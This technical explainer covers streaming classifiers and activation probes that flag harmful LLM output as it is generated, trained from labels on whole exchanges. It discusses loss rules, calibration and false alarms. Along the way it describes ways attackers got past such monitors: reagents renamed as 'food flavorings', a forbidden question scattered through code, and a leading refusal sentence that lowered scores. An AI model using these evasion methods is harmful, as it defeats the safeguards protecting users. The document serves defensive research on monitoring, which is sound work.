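# Detecting harmful AI responses while they are being generated, with labels only for whole exchanges

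## What does a streaming monitor do, and why are its labels for whole exchanges?

A streaming monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's response as the model writes it and can cut the response off partway. Companies that run chatbots use these monitors to catch harmful responses that the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests didn't prevent. The monitor has to judge unfinished text, but the examples it learns from usually have a single label, harmful or harmless, for a complete exchange (the user's prompt and the model's whole response). That label doesn't show where in the response the harm began.

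Language models generate text in tokens, which are units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats the process. Since a full answer takes a while to produce, most services show each token as it arrives. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out that users therefore read parts of a response before anyone has checked it. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. A monitor is causal if its score at position t depends only on the prefix x_1, ..., x_t.

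The prompt belongs in the prefix because whether a response such as "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*). Attackers exploit monitors that read only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes users who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a reader who hasn't seen the instruction that set up the code.

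Suppose a user asks how to store a garden pesticide safely, and the response runs to 400 tokens. The first 250 deal with gloves, ventilation and locked cupboards. The last 150 give instructions for making something that the provider's policy prohibits. Position 251 is the onset, the first position at which the response has become harmful. Lenin and colleagues describe nearly the same case as a real way that well-trained models can fail. A filter on prompts would not help, because the question is harmless.

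### Delay or exposure

A provider could check the pesticide answer with a full-response classifier, which gives a result only once the response is complete. The provider must then either hold the text back until the result arrives or show it and perhaps withdraw it. At 50 tokens a second, holding it back leaves the screen blank for eight seconds for this answer and much longer for a long one. If the provider shows the text and then withdraws it, the user has already had the instructions on screen and may have copied them.

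Commercial tools offer both settings. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that buffers one or more chunks of the response and scans them before release. The alternative mode sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks whatever follows the first bad one. OpenAI's guardrails toolkit also uses blocking by default, and *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating text may briefly appear when streaming is on.

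A streaming monitor reduces both the delay and the user's exposure to harmful text. If it scores each token before release, it delays each token by the time one score takes. Lenin and colleagues measured 0.37 milliseconds for their classifier, with 64 responses running at once on a single H100 processor. Some exposure remains because a monitor normally needs a little harmful text before it can recognise the harm. If its score crosses the threshold at token 290 of the pesticide answer, 40 tokens after the onset, the user may have read the start of the instructions.

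Some systems combine a streaming monitor with a second review. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), classifiers for cyber and biological misuse check that model's output as it is generated. In higher-risk cases, a detection can pause the response while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. If the larger model judges the output disallowed, the system withholds it.

All of this assumes that generation stops when the monitor flags a response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, paid outside testers to break a guarded model. One report looked at first like a complete success because an implementation error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the response.

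Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, note that some products run a full-response classifier repeatedly on the growing prefix instead of building a special monitor. They object that the classifier has to reprocess the whole text at each step, which wastes computation. They also object that, because it was trained on complete responses, it is most accurate when the response is nearly complete, so it tends to stop harmful output late.

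### Two kinds of monitor

The first kind is a separate text classifier, a language model that takes the prompt and response as text and is usually smaller than the model it monitors. Sharma and colleagues took an existing language model and added a linear output layer that gives a harmfulness score at every token. The classifier keeps its intermediate results from earlier tokens, so each new token takes one step of computation, without reprocessing the earlier ones.

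The second kind is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, on the internal activations of the monitored model itself. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer to predict the next token. Since the model has to compute them anyway, a linear probe adds only a weighted sum. *PGuard* (2026) describes how the hidden state at position t serves to assess the text up to and including token t, while the same pass through the model predicts token t+1.

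Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much computation this saves. A probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Although the probe takes less compute, the same researchers found that it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Their production system therefore uses both kinds. A probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a text classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also lists activation classifiers among the new safeguards on two of the three models in that family.

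### From a score to a flag

Both kinds of monitor produce a raw score, the logit z, which can be any number. For a linear probe it is

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

where ψ_t holds the activations at position t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1+exp(-z)), turns the logit into a probability p between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of -3 gives about 0.05.

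Training needs a measure of how wrong a probability is. The usual one is binary cross-entropy, which for a label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is

loss = -[y·log(p) + (1 - y)·log(1 - p)]

If the label is 1, the loss is about 0.13 when the classifier gives 0.88 and about 3 when it gives 0.05. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, and training adjusts the weights to make them rarer.

The provider picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any score that crosses it. In the simplest design, a single crossing anywhere in the response stops it, so whether an exchange is flagged depends on its highest score. Suppose three harmful exchanges have peak scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and four harmless ones have peaks of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags two of the three harmful exchanges, a true-positive rate of 67%, and one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive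 rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm and still catches the same two harmful exchanges. Lowering it to 0.3 catches all three but brings the false alarm back.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The seven exchanges make twelve harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful exchange scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.40 and the harmless one scores 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores.

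A monitor with a high AUROC can still be poor, because providers care only about the part of the curve where false positives are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which a hundred are harmful. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt about 10,000 harmless exchanges a day to catch at most a hundred harmful ones. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate and measure the share of harmful exchanges the monitor catches at that rate. This measure can differ widely from AUROC. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) started with a probe that had an AUROC of 97.40%, and changing the training objective still raised the true-positive rate at 1% false positives by 35.55%.

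Deployed systems work at far lower rates than 1%. In their probe experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. That 0.05% includes correctly flagged queries, so it is not strictly a false-positive rate, but it is probably close to one because harmful requests are so rare. False alarms can disrupt users' work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that its safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

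Lenin and colleagues add two kinds of error that occur only in streaming. A monitor can flag a prefix of a response that would have stayed safe, or it can flag a harmful response after the user has seen the harm. The ordinary true-positive rate does not measure how late a flag is. A flag at token 399 of the pesticide answer counts as a success just as a flag at token 260 does, so timeliness must be measured separately.

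### Where the labels come from

Much of the training data is synthetic. Sharma and colleagues start with what they call a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for permitted and restricted content. In their chemical-weapons example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. A model without safety training writes queries for each category, then writes both harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The responses need no separate labeling, because the researchers know which kind they requested. But they don't specify where in a harmful response the harm should start, so the label applies only to the response as a whole.

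Human raters are the second source of labels. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, two public datasets often used in this field, pair questions and answers with human judgements of safety. Other models are the third source. Li and colleagues labelled newly generated responses by majority vote of three automatic moderation tools. For their probe, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels of their synthetic data with graded ones from a larger classifier, and found that both kinds worked about equally well. In all of these cases, a human or a model judges a finished exchange and gives it a single label.

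Most public safety datasets lack labels for individual tokens, partly because marking them by hand is costly and hard to scale (Wei, Yang and colleagues, *ADTGuard*, 2026). The training sets can be very large. Lenin and colleagues trained their English model on 584,575 responses, and they put the training sets of two competing systems at 1.19 million and 54.1 million samples.

Money would not solve the whole problem, though. *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls token labels inherently subjective, since the harm in a token often depends on distant context. In the pesticide answer, one annotator might mark the onset where the response first names the prohibited product, another at the first ingredient, and a third at the first usable quantity. Lenin and colleagues define the onset as the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe. That convention is clear, but someone still has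 to decide which span it is. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures timing on 813 unsafe responses, and even in this test set the onset is marked only to the sentence.

How much information a single label loses depends on the data. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the first of Lenin and colleagues' two English training sets, only 3,122, or 2.2%, contain any safe text before the harm. In the other 98%, the harm starts at the first token, so the label for the exchange is correct at every position in the response. Li and colleagues had a language model judge responses sentence by sentence, and it marked only 46% of the sentences in harmful responses to harmful prompts as harmful. This doesn't contradict the first result, because it measures how much of the text is harmful rather than where the harm starts. The 2.2% is still a problem for anyone building a streaming monitor, because such a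 monitor is most useful when a response turns harmful late, and a corpus like Lenin and colleagues' has very few of those responses.

### The mismatch

He and colleagues state the problem most plainly. The training data are N pairs (x, y). Each x is an exchange, a sequence of tokens x_1, ..., x_T, and each y is a single label, 0 or 1, for all of it. The monitor must estimate, at every position t from 1 to T,

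p(y = 1 | x_1, ..., x_t)

In their data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, an exchange averages about 3,000 tokens, so there is one label for about 3,000 estimates. The monitor has the same text as the judge who gave the label only at the last estimate, where t = T. At every earlier estimate, the label depends partly on text that does not exist yet.

A classifier that learns only from labels on final tokens may therefore judge completed responses accurately and still fail to detect unsafe content early, as *Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns. For the pesticide answer, the data contain y = 1 and nothing that distinguishes token 100, in the middle of the advice about gloves, from token 300. The simplest way to train on such data is to copy the label to all positions, which labels the advice about gloves "harmful" too. Wei and colleagues count that as an error in the labels,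 but Sharma and colleagues did it on purpose because they wanted each score to predict the verdict on the full response.

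## What should a score on an unfinished response mean?

Whether copying the label is a mistake depends on what the score should estimate. If it should estimate whether the text so far is harmful, the label "harmful" is wrong for the advice about gloves. But it is a correct observation if the score should forecast how the exchange will end, because this exchange ended in harm.

### Verdict, forecast and expected harm

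A verdict on the prefix is 1 if the text so far is already harmful and 0 if it isn't. Lenin and colleagues train for this target by labelling every token before the harm begins as safe and every token from that point on as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes monitors from Alibaba's Qwen team that have the same target. To help locate where the harm begins, the team asks a large language model whether a prefix is unsafe in its current state, and tells it not to predict what comes next.

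A forecast is the chance p_t that the whole exchange will be labelled harmful, and He and colleagues want a monitor to estimate it at every position.

The expected harm of likely continuations needs one more ingredient, a generator q. This is a language model, or a mixture of several, that continues the text from the prefix. *Predict, Don't React* defines the target as

V_t = E[O(x_1, ..., x_t, continuation)], with the continuation drawn from q

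where O is a judge that scores each finished response between 0 and 1. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use the monitored model itself as the generator and a judge that answers only 0 or 1. Their version is therefore the probability that this particular model, continuing from here, will produce an unsafe response.

The forecast equals the expected harm if the judge agrees with the training labels and q is the process that wrote the endings in the training data. Usually q is a different process, because models without safety training write many of the harmful training responses, while the model in deployment would mostly refuse. A graded judge adds another difference, since an expected harm of 0.2 can mean that one continuation in five is wholly harmful or that all of them are mildly harmful.

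The table applies these targets to the pesticide answer, using invented numbers. In this example, 100 training exchanges open with the same prompt and the same 100 tokens of response, and 30 of them end in harm. The words just before token 251 are "The same product can also be turned into".

| Position in the response | Verdict | Forecast from the training data | Expected harm, safety-trained generator | Expected harm, generator without safety training |
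|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 100, advice about gloves | 0 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Token 250, just before the onset | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Token 300, inside the instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At token 250 nothing harmful has appeared, but a reader can guess what is coming. *Predict, Don't React* gives a starker example, the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". A verdict on the text so far may still be "safe", because the prefix contains no instructions yet, but the expected harm is high if the likely continuations are harmful.

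The last two columns differ because the generator can be chosen. *Predict, Don't React* advises against generators that turn harmful after any generic opening, and also against ones that refuse so often that they hide the risk. The Qwen team ran into the first problem. Some language models drift into harmful text whatever the token is, so even a harmless token can have a high share of unsafe continuations. The team therefore accepts a position as the onset only if at least 85% of the sampled continuations are unsafe and the judge also finds the prefix unsafe on its own.

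If any harmful passage makes the whole exchange harmful, an opening with a verdict of 1 must also have a forecast of 1. So if the forecast is below 1, the verdict must be 0, because some exchange with exactly this opening ended harmless. But a forecast of 1 does not imply a verdict of 1, because an opening can always lead to harm and still be harmless itself.

The same distinction arises in research on mathematical reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) separates models that check whether the current step of a solution is correct from "value models", which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Researchers who make their training labels by sampling continuations are in effect training a value model, even if they wanted a checker. The analogy is imperfect because a solver can recover from a wrong step and still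 get the right answer, but a safe closing paragraph doesn't undo harmful instructions.

Forecasting from a partial text is older than streaming monitors. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a predictor on partial sequences to estimate whether the finished text would have an attribute such as formality, and used its output to adjust a language model's next-token probabilities. They needed a forecast because they wanted to steer text that didn't exist yet, but someone deciding whether to cut off an answer may not need one.

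### Why copied labels produce a forecast

Sharma and colleagues' loss adds up the binary cross-entropy at every position, with the exchange's label y at all of them. (A second term, for predicting the next token, serves as regularization.) To see what this rewards, take one prefix that opens n training exchanges, of which k are harmful. The monitor is causal, so it must give the prefix the same probability p in all n of them. The prefix then contributes

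loss(p) = -[k·log(p) + (n - k)·log(1 - p)]

The derivative with respect to p is

-k/p + (n - k)/(1 - p)

The derivative is zero when k·(1 - p) = (n - k)·p, which gives p = k/n. It is negative below that value and positive above it, so the minimum is at p = k/n. As the amount of data grows, k/n approaches P(y = 1 | prefix), which is the forecast.

Each harmful exchange pushes the logit of the shared prefix up with strength 1 - p, and each harmless one pushes it down with strength p. The score settles where the total upward and downward pushes balance, whether or not the prefix itself contains any harm.

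Cunningham and colleagues use the smallest possible example, in which two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful (n = 2, k = 1). Training on copied labels pushes the score to 0.5 throughout the opening, where the combined loss for the two exchanges is about 1.39 at each shared position. A score of 0.1 would describe the opening more accurately, but the loss would be about 2.41.

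If 30 of 100 exchanges with the same opening end harmfully, the best score for that opening is 0.30, which gives an average loss of 0.61. A monitor that scored it 0.01 would have an average loss of 1.39, because it would do slightly better on the 70 harmless exchanges but far worse on the 30 harmful ones.

The score depends on how the trainer combines the losses from each position. Suppose the harmful exchange has 400 scored positions, the harmless one has 200, and the trainer divides each exchange's loss by its length. The harmful label then has half the weight of the harmless one at every position the two exchanges share, and the score there settles at 1/3. Sharma and colleagues sum the losses instead, which avoids this at any single prefix.

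The derivation also assumes that the monitor can give every prefix its own score. In real data, long prefixes hardly ever repeat word for word, so a trained monitor averages over similar prefixes. A linear probe can distinguish prefixes only by a weighted sum of their activations. Its score is therefore an approximate forecast for a group of similar prefixes, and a prefix can score high because others like it in the training data came from exchanges labeled harmful.

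### A correct forecast and a wrong verdict

Cunningham and colleagues treat the 0.5 as an error because the shared opening is "genuinely harmless". They change the loss to give very little weight to positions the probe scores as harmless, so it can score the opening low without a penalty. As a forecast, however, 0.5 is correct. Nothing in the opening distinguishes the two exchanges, so no monitor could forecast better before they diverge.

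The forecast can rise before the user has seen anything harmful, whereas a verdict can flag harm only after it has appeared. The forecast also needs no labels beyond the existing ones for whole exchanges. For some kinds of harm, a 30% risk is a good reason to act even if the text so far is harmless.

Treating the score as a forecast ignores the option of waiting. If a provider stops all 100 exchanges at the opening, it prevents 30 harmful endings but interrupts 70 harmless answers. If it waited until the harm began, a good monitor could stop the same 30 within a few tokens and leave the other 70 alone. A provider can also point to the passage that caused a verdict, but it can't do that for a forecast, so a complaint from one of the 70 users would be hard to answer.

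Some prefixes are ambiguous however the monitor is trained. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which can continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. To test whether their monitor could tell such continuations apart, they built 332 matched pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through while the other stays harmless.

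One monitor was trained on data containing hardly any responses that turn harmful late. It was tested on pairs made up of a harmful response and its safe twin. It flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged the safe twin alone. On the harmful responses, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

The safe twins rule out foresight as the explanation for a flag 40 tokens early, because a monitor that predicted the harm would have treated the two responses differently. Lenin and colleagues conclude that this monitor was scoring the prompt, which both twins share. It had therefore learned something close to a forecast made before the response begins, even though their labels followed the onset. Because the training data has so few late onsets, verdict labels and copied labels are nearly the same.

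Forecasts of harm can also be too low. An opening refusal usually precedes a harmless response, so a sensible forecast falls when one appears. An earlier model in Lenin and colleagues' series missed harmful responses when an attacker put a single refusal sentence in front of them. If a response begins with "I can't help with that" and then gives a procedure, the researchers now count it as unsafe from the start of the procedure.

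The better target therefore depends on what a flag does. If a flag ends the response, a score close to a verdict is better for ordinary traffic, since most people whose exchanges have alarming openings have done nothing wrong. If it only sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, as the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' production system does, a mistaken forecast uses some extra computation and the user may never notice.

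### The number depends on the training mix

The 0.5 in the two-exchange example is high because someone put one harmful ending in the data for every harmless one. The chance that an exact prefix leads to a harmful ending depends only on how it is continued, and researchers who build training sets deliberately commission harmful continuations. Lenin and colleagues' two English training sets are 30.2% and 50.2% unsafe, much higher shares than in real traffic.

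Bayes' rule shows how to adjust the forecast. In terms of odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, it is

odds after seeing the prefix = [P(prefix | harmful) / P(prefix | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

The first bracket measures how much more typical the prefix is of harmful exchanges than of harmless ones. The second contains only the base rate, the overall share of harmful exchanges. If only the base rate changes between training and deployment, the first bracket stays the same.

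On balanced data the base-rate odds are 1. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful in deployment, they are 1/999. A prefix that scored 0.5 in training had odds of 1, so it now has odds of 1/999 and a probability of 0.001. A score of 0.99 falls to about 0.09, and only a training score of 0.999 still means an even chance. For logits, the correction is a constant shift:

z_new = z - log[π/(1 - π)] + log[π'/(1 - π')]

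with π the harmful share in training and π' the share in deployment. In this example every logit drops by about 6.9.

The correction removes much of the difference between the forecast and the verdict on harmless openings. For the advice about gloves, the forecast is 0.001 and the verdict is 0. The two still differ when a harmful ending is actually likely, for instance after a jailbreak prompt that often works.

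The shift is the same for all logits, so it doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUROC. A provider needs the correction if it reads a score of 0.5 as "probably harmful", but not if it picks its threshold by measuring how often the monitor flags ordinary conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat.

In practice, the base rate is rarely the only thing that changes between training data and real traffic. Researchers fill the harmless half of a training set with borderline cases, such as defensive explanations of an exploit, which are much rarer in ordinary traffic. Attackers write prompts unlike those in the harmful half. No single value of π describes Lenin and colleagues' released English model, because it averages the weights of two models trained on different mixes.

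### How a calibrated forecast moves

A forecast is calibrated if its scores match how often harm occurs. For example, 30% of the prefixes that score 0.30 should belong to exchanges that end in harm. The ideal forecast p_t meets a stronger condition, since it is the exact probability that the exchange ends in harm, given everything in the prefix.

Such a forecast can't drift in a predictable direction. Suppose the pesticide answer stands at 0.30 at token 100. The next passage turns out either reassuring, with probability 0.75, and the forecast falls to 0.10, or alarming, with probability 0.25, and it rises to 0.90. The average of the next values is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30, the current value. If the average were higher, the forecast at token 100 should already have been higher. In symbols,

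E[p_(t+1) | x_1, ..., x_t] = p_t

A sequence with this property is a martingale. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) explains that successive probabilities of a fixed event form a martingale as information accumulates. A verdict behaves differently because it can change from 0 to 1 but not back.

A streaming monitor acts the first time its score reaches a threshold c, and the score has hundreds of chances to reach it. If the score is an ideal forecast, the martingale property limits how many false alarms these repeated chances can produce. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026), which is about win probabilities in sport, proves a bound on how often a forecast ever reaches a given level.

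Let p_0 be the forecast from the prompt alone, and suppose that it is below c. Follow the forecast until it first reaches c, or to the end of the response if it never does. A martingale stopped by such a rule still has an average of p_0. In the exchanges that cross, the stopped value is at least c. In the others it is 0, because a harmful exchange ends at 1 and would have crossed. Therefore

p_0 ≥ c × P(ever crossing c), so P(ever crossing c) ≤ p_0/c

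Among the exchanges whose forecast crosses the threshold c, the average forecast at the crossing is at least c. Since the forecast is exact, at least a share c of these exchanges would end in harm if nobody stopped them.

Of the exchanges that continue from the opening scored 0.30, at most a third will ever cross a threshold of 0.90, and at least 90% of those will end in harm. Up to one flag in ten will fall on an exchange that would have ended harmlessly. Such flags don't show that the score was bad, just as a team's loss after reaching a 90% chance of winning doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

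If a service handles a million exchanges, with p_0 = 0.001 for each and c = 0.5, the forecasts for at most 2,000 of them would cross c on average. These would include all of the roughly 1,000 harmful exchanges, leaving at most about 1,000 false alarms, a false-positive rate of only about 0.1%. But the theorem does not limit the delay, so the forecast for a harmful exchange might not cross c until the last token.

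### Why real monitors lose these guarantees

The proof requires a forecast that is exact at every prefix. Huang and colleagues measured how far existing monitors are from this standard after ten tokens of response. They tested three language models on three sets of prompts. To estimate the true risk of a prefix, they sampled 16 continuations and counted how many a judge model labeled unsafe. They then calculated the expected calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between predicted and estimated risk.

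For a linear probe, the error ranged from 0.45 to 0.69 across the nine combinations. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team's streaming monitor, it ranged from 0.009 to 0.32. Huang and colleagues trained their own monitor directly on such risk estimates and got 0.007 to 0.099. The comparison is a little unfair because Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to predict the verdict, but it shows that a provider can't put a number between 0 and 1 from such a monitor into the formula p_0/c.

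Good calibration on complete responses doesn't solve this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a classifier with well-calibrated scores. In a streaming test, the researchers fed it harmful answers one sentence at a time and stopped at the first score above a threshold chosen for early interception. It interrupted 95.0% of the answers before the end, at a median of 7% of the way through. The test used only harmful answers, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones would cross the same threshold at some point.

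Even calibration at each position separately isn't enough. Suppose a monitor uses only the latest sentence and gives the correct probability of harm among exchanges with such a sentence at that position. Each score is calibrated, but because the monitor ignores earlier evidence, its scores jump around and the martingale property fails. Stopping at the first crossing then selects for upward jumps. If a harmless response had an independent 0.1% chance of a spurious crossing at each of 400 tokens, it would have a 33% chance of at least one. Neighbouring scores are correlated in practice, so the real figure would be lower, but the bound p_0/c no longer applies.

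Designers also deliberately make some common choices that break the property. Late in training, Sharma and colleagues replace the score at each position with the highest score so far. That score can never fall, so it can't be a calibrated forecast for a response that starts alarmingly and turns out harmless. Averaging over recent tokens makes the score lag behind the evidence, so its next change is partly predictable. Both choices may still produce better blocking decisions.

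A provider could at least test for the property. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops tests for repeated forecasts of one fixed event, which statisticians had discussed much less than forecasts of a new event each time. These tests need to know how each response ended, and nobody learns that if the monitor stops the response. In a shadow deployment, such as the one Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, the monitor scores responses but lets them finish. Attackers remain a problem even then, because they search for prefixes on which the monitor's forecast is wrong.

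## How can token scores be learned from labels on whole exchanges?

Researchers in other fields have long trained classifiers on data labeled only in groups, which they call multiple-instance learning. An early example comes from chemistry. A molecule can fold into many shapes, and a chemist can measure whether it binds to a receptor but not which shape binds. In the terms of *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016), the molecule is a bag, its shapes are instances, and only the bag has a label.

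The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. If v_1, ..., v_T are the hidden labels of the instances (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the label of the bag is

y = max(v_1, ..., v_T)

The positive instances are called witnesses, and their share of a positive bag is the witness rate.

For a streaming monitor, the exchange is the bag and its positions are the instances. Let v_t be the verdict on the prefix up to position t. If a response has 400 tokens, the label "harmless" means that all 400 verdicts are "harmless", while the label "harmful" is consistent with 400 different sequences of verdicts, one for each position where the harm could begin.

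### Where the assumption fails

Some bags are positive although no single instance is. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of detecting traffic jams in photographs, where a jam consists of many cars and no single car is enough. Similarly, a response can be harmful because it names an ingredient in one paragraph, a quantity in another and a temperature in a third, even though a school textbook might contain any one of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who deliberately scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble them.

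The standard assumption is false for such a response if the instances are separate passages, but it holds if they are prefixes, because a prefix becomes harmful once it includes the last necessary piece. With prefixes, the monitor must combine evidence from far apart in the text, which is hard for a linear probe unless the monitored model's activations already combine it.

Some of the theory also assumes that the instances in each bag are drawn independently. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) cites a result by Blum and Kalai that, under this assumption, reduces multiple-instance learning to ordinary learning in which only one of the two labels can be wrong. The positions in an exchange are far from independent, since they share a prompt and each prefix contains all the earlier ones.

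Carbonneau and colleagues warn that, because of this dependence, a classifier meant to recognise active shapes may learn to recognise molecules instead. They add that the classifier tends to score a negative instance as positive if it often appears alongside a positive one. A monitor can likewise learn to recognise prompts, and the one that Lenin and colleagues tested on matched pairs apparently did.

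### Five rules on five tokens

To train on exchange-level labels, a researcher needs a rule that connects the token scores to the single label. Let ℓ(y, p) be the binary cross-entropy for label y and probability p, σ the sigmoid function and z_t the logit at position t. The basic rules are:

- Label copying: loss = Σ_t ℓ(y, σ(z_t))
- Last token: loss = ℓ(y, σ(z_T))
- Mean: loss = ℓ(y, σ((z_1 + ... + z_T)/T))
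- Maximum: loss = ℓ(y, σ(max_t z_t))
- Cumulative maximum: loss = Σ_t ℓ(y, σ(max_(s≤t) z_s))

Suppose a harmful exchange has five tokens, the harm begins at token 4, and the logits are -2, 0, -1, 2 and 1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.50, 0.27, 0.88 and 0.73. The table shows the loss under each rule and how strongly a training step pushes each token's logit upward (the gradient).

| Rule | Loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 (onset) | Token 5 |
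|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label copying | 4.57 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Last token | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Cumulative maximum | 3.77 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

A token's score can change even when its own gradient is zero, because the same weights produce all the scores. The rule determines which tokens influence those weights, but an update from token 4 also changes the score of any token with similar activations.

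Label copying, which *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) calls SimpleMIL, pushes the lowest token score upward the hardest. In this example, that score belongs to token 1, a harmless token that the scorer had right. The typical error is to score harmless text too high when it often precedes harm.

The last-token rule uses only the score at the last token, when the monitor has read the whole exchange. The loss does not depend on the scores at tokens 1 to 4, so they may be too high or too low.

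Training on the mean pushes every token's logit equally, so the scores of harmless tokens in a harmful exchange rise along with those of the harmful ones. It also only weakly corrects spikes in harmless exchanges. If the same five logits came from a harmless exchange, their mean would be 0 and training would push token 4 down by only 0.10, although its score of 0.88 would have stopped the response. Training on the maximum would push it down by 0.88.

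The maximum follows the standard assumption exactly, but only one token per exchange receives a gradient. Token 5 is also harmful but contributes nothing, so the scorer may learn the most obvious sign of harm and miss the others. Averaging the K highest scores is a compromise. The maximum can also select the wrong token. If token 2 happened to score highest early in training, the rule would raise its score further and might never move on to token 4.

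The cumulative maximum shows at each position whether the monitor would have flagged the response by then. Token 2 has the highest score so far at positions 2 and 3, so the loss pushes it twice, for a total of 1.00, the largest in the table. This repetition is useful in a harmless exchange, because the loss counts a false alarm again at every later position. If this exchange were harmless, token 4 would get a downward push of 1.76, twice what it gets from the plain maximum.

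### The blend in the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier with a mixture of label copying and the cumulative maximum. Label copying judges each position by its own probability, so every token has a gradient and training is stable. The cumulative maximum uses the highest probability so far, which is closer to how the classifier works in use, because a deployed classifier can't undo a decision to stop. They found that it also performed better, but its gradient flows only through the top-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

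They therefore moved gradually from one to the other. The probability that enters the loss at position t is

p_t = (1 - ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·max_(s≤t) σ(z_s)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises linearly to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. Halfway through this increase, the probability at token 3 in the five-token example is 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.38. Token 3 still has its own gradient at that point, and so does token 2.

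There is little evidence for this schedule. Sharma and colleagues list it among their practical tips and note that they did not rigorously validate all of them in controlled experiments. In later probe experiments, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports better results from a softmax-weighted loss with smoothing than from either the cumulative maximum or the blend.

Sharma and colleagues compared the linear output layer with describing the task in a prompt and having the model predict the words of the verdict. The prompted approach worked better for both their input and output classifiers, though the gain was smaller for the output classifier. They suggest it worked better because the task is closer to what the model learned in pretraining, it adds no new weights that could overfit, and the prompt explains what to look for. They still used the linear layer for outputs because it made streaming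 simpler, giving up some accuracy to get a score at every token.

They also checked whether the classifier stopped responses in time. They took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, cut each blocked output at the first token that scored above the threshold, and had a language model judge whether the text before the cut was harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. This is good evidence that the classifier rarely flagged responses too late. The test couldn't detect flags that came too early, because every case was an attack and a flag during a harmless opening counted as a success.

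### One score per exchange is not a streaming score

Many probe studies train on a pooled score and report how well it classifies whole texts. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of pooling in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes were trained to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could have serious consequences, and GPT-4o supplied the labels. They trained the probes on synthetic text, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on other datasets.

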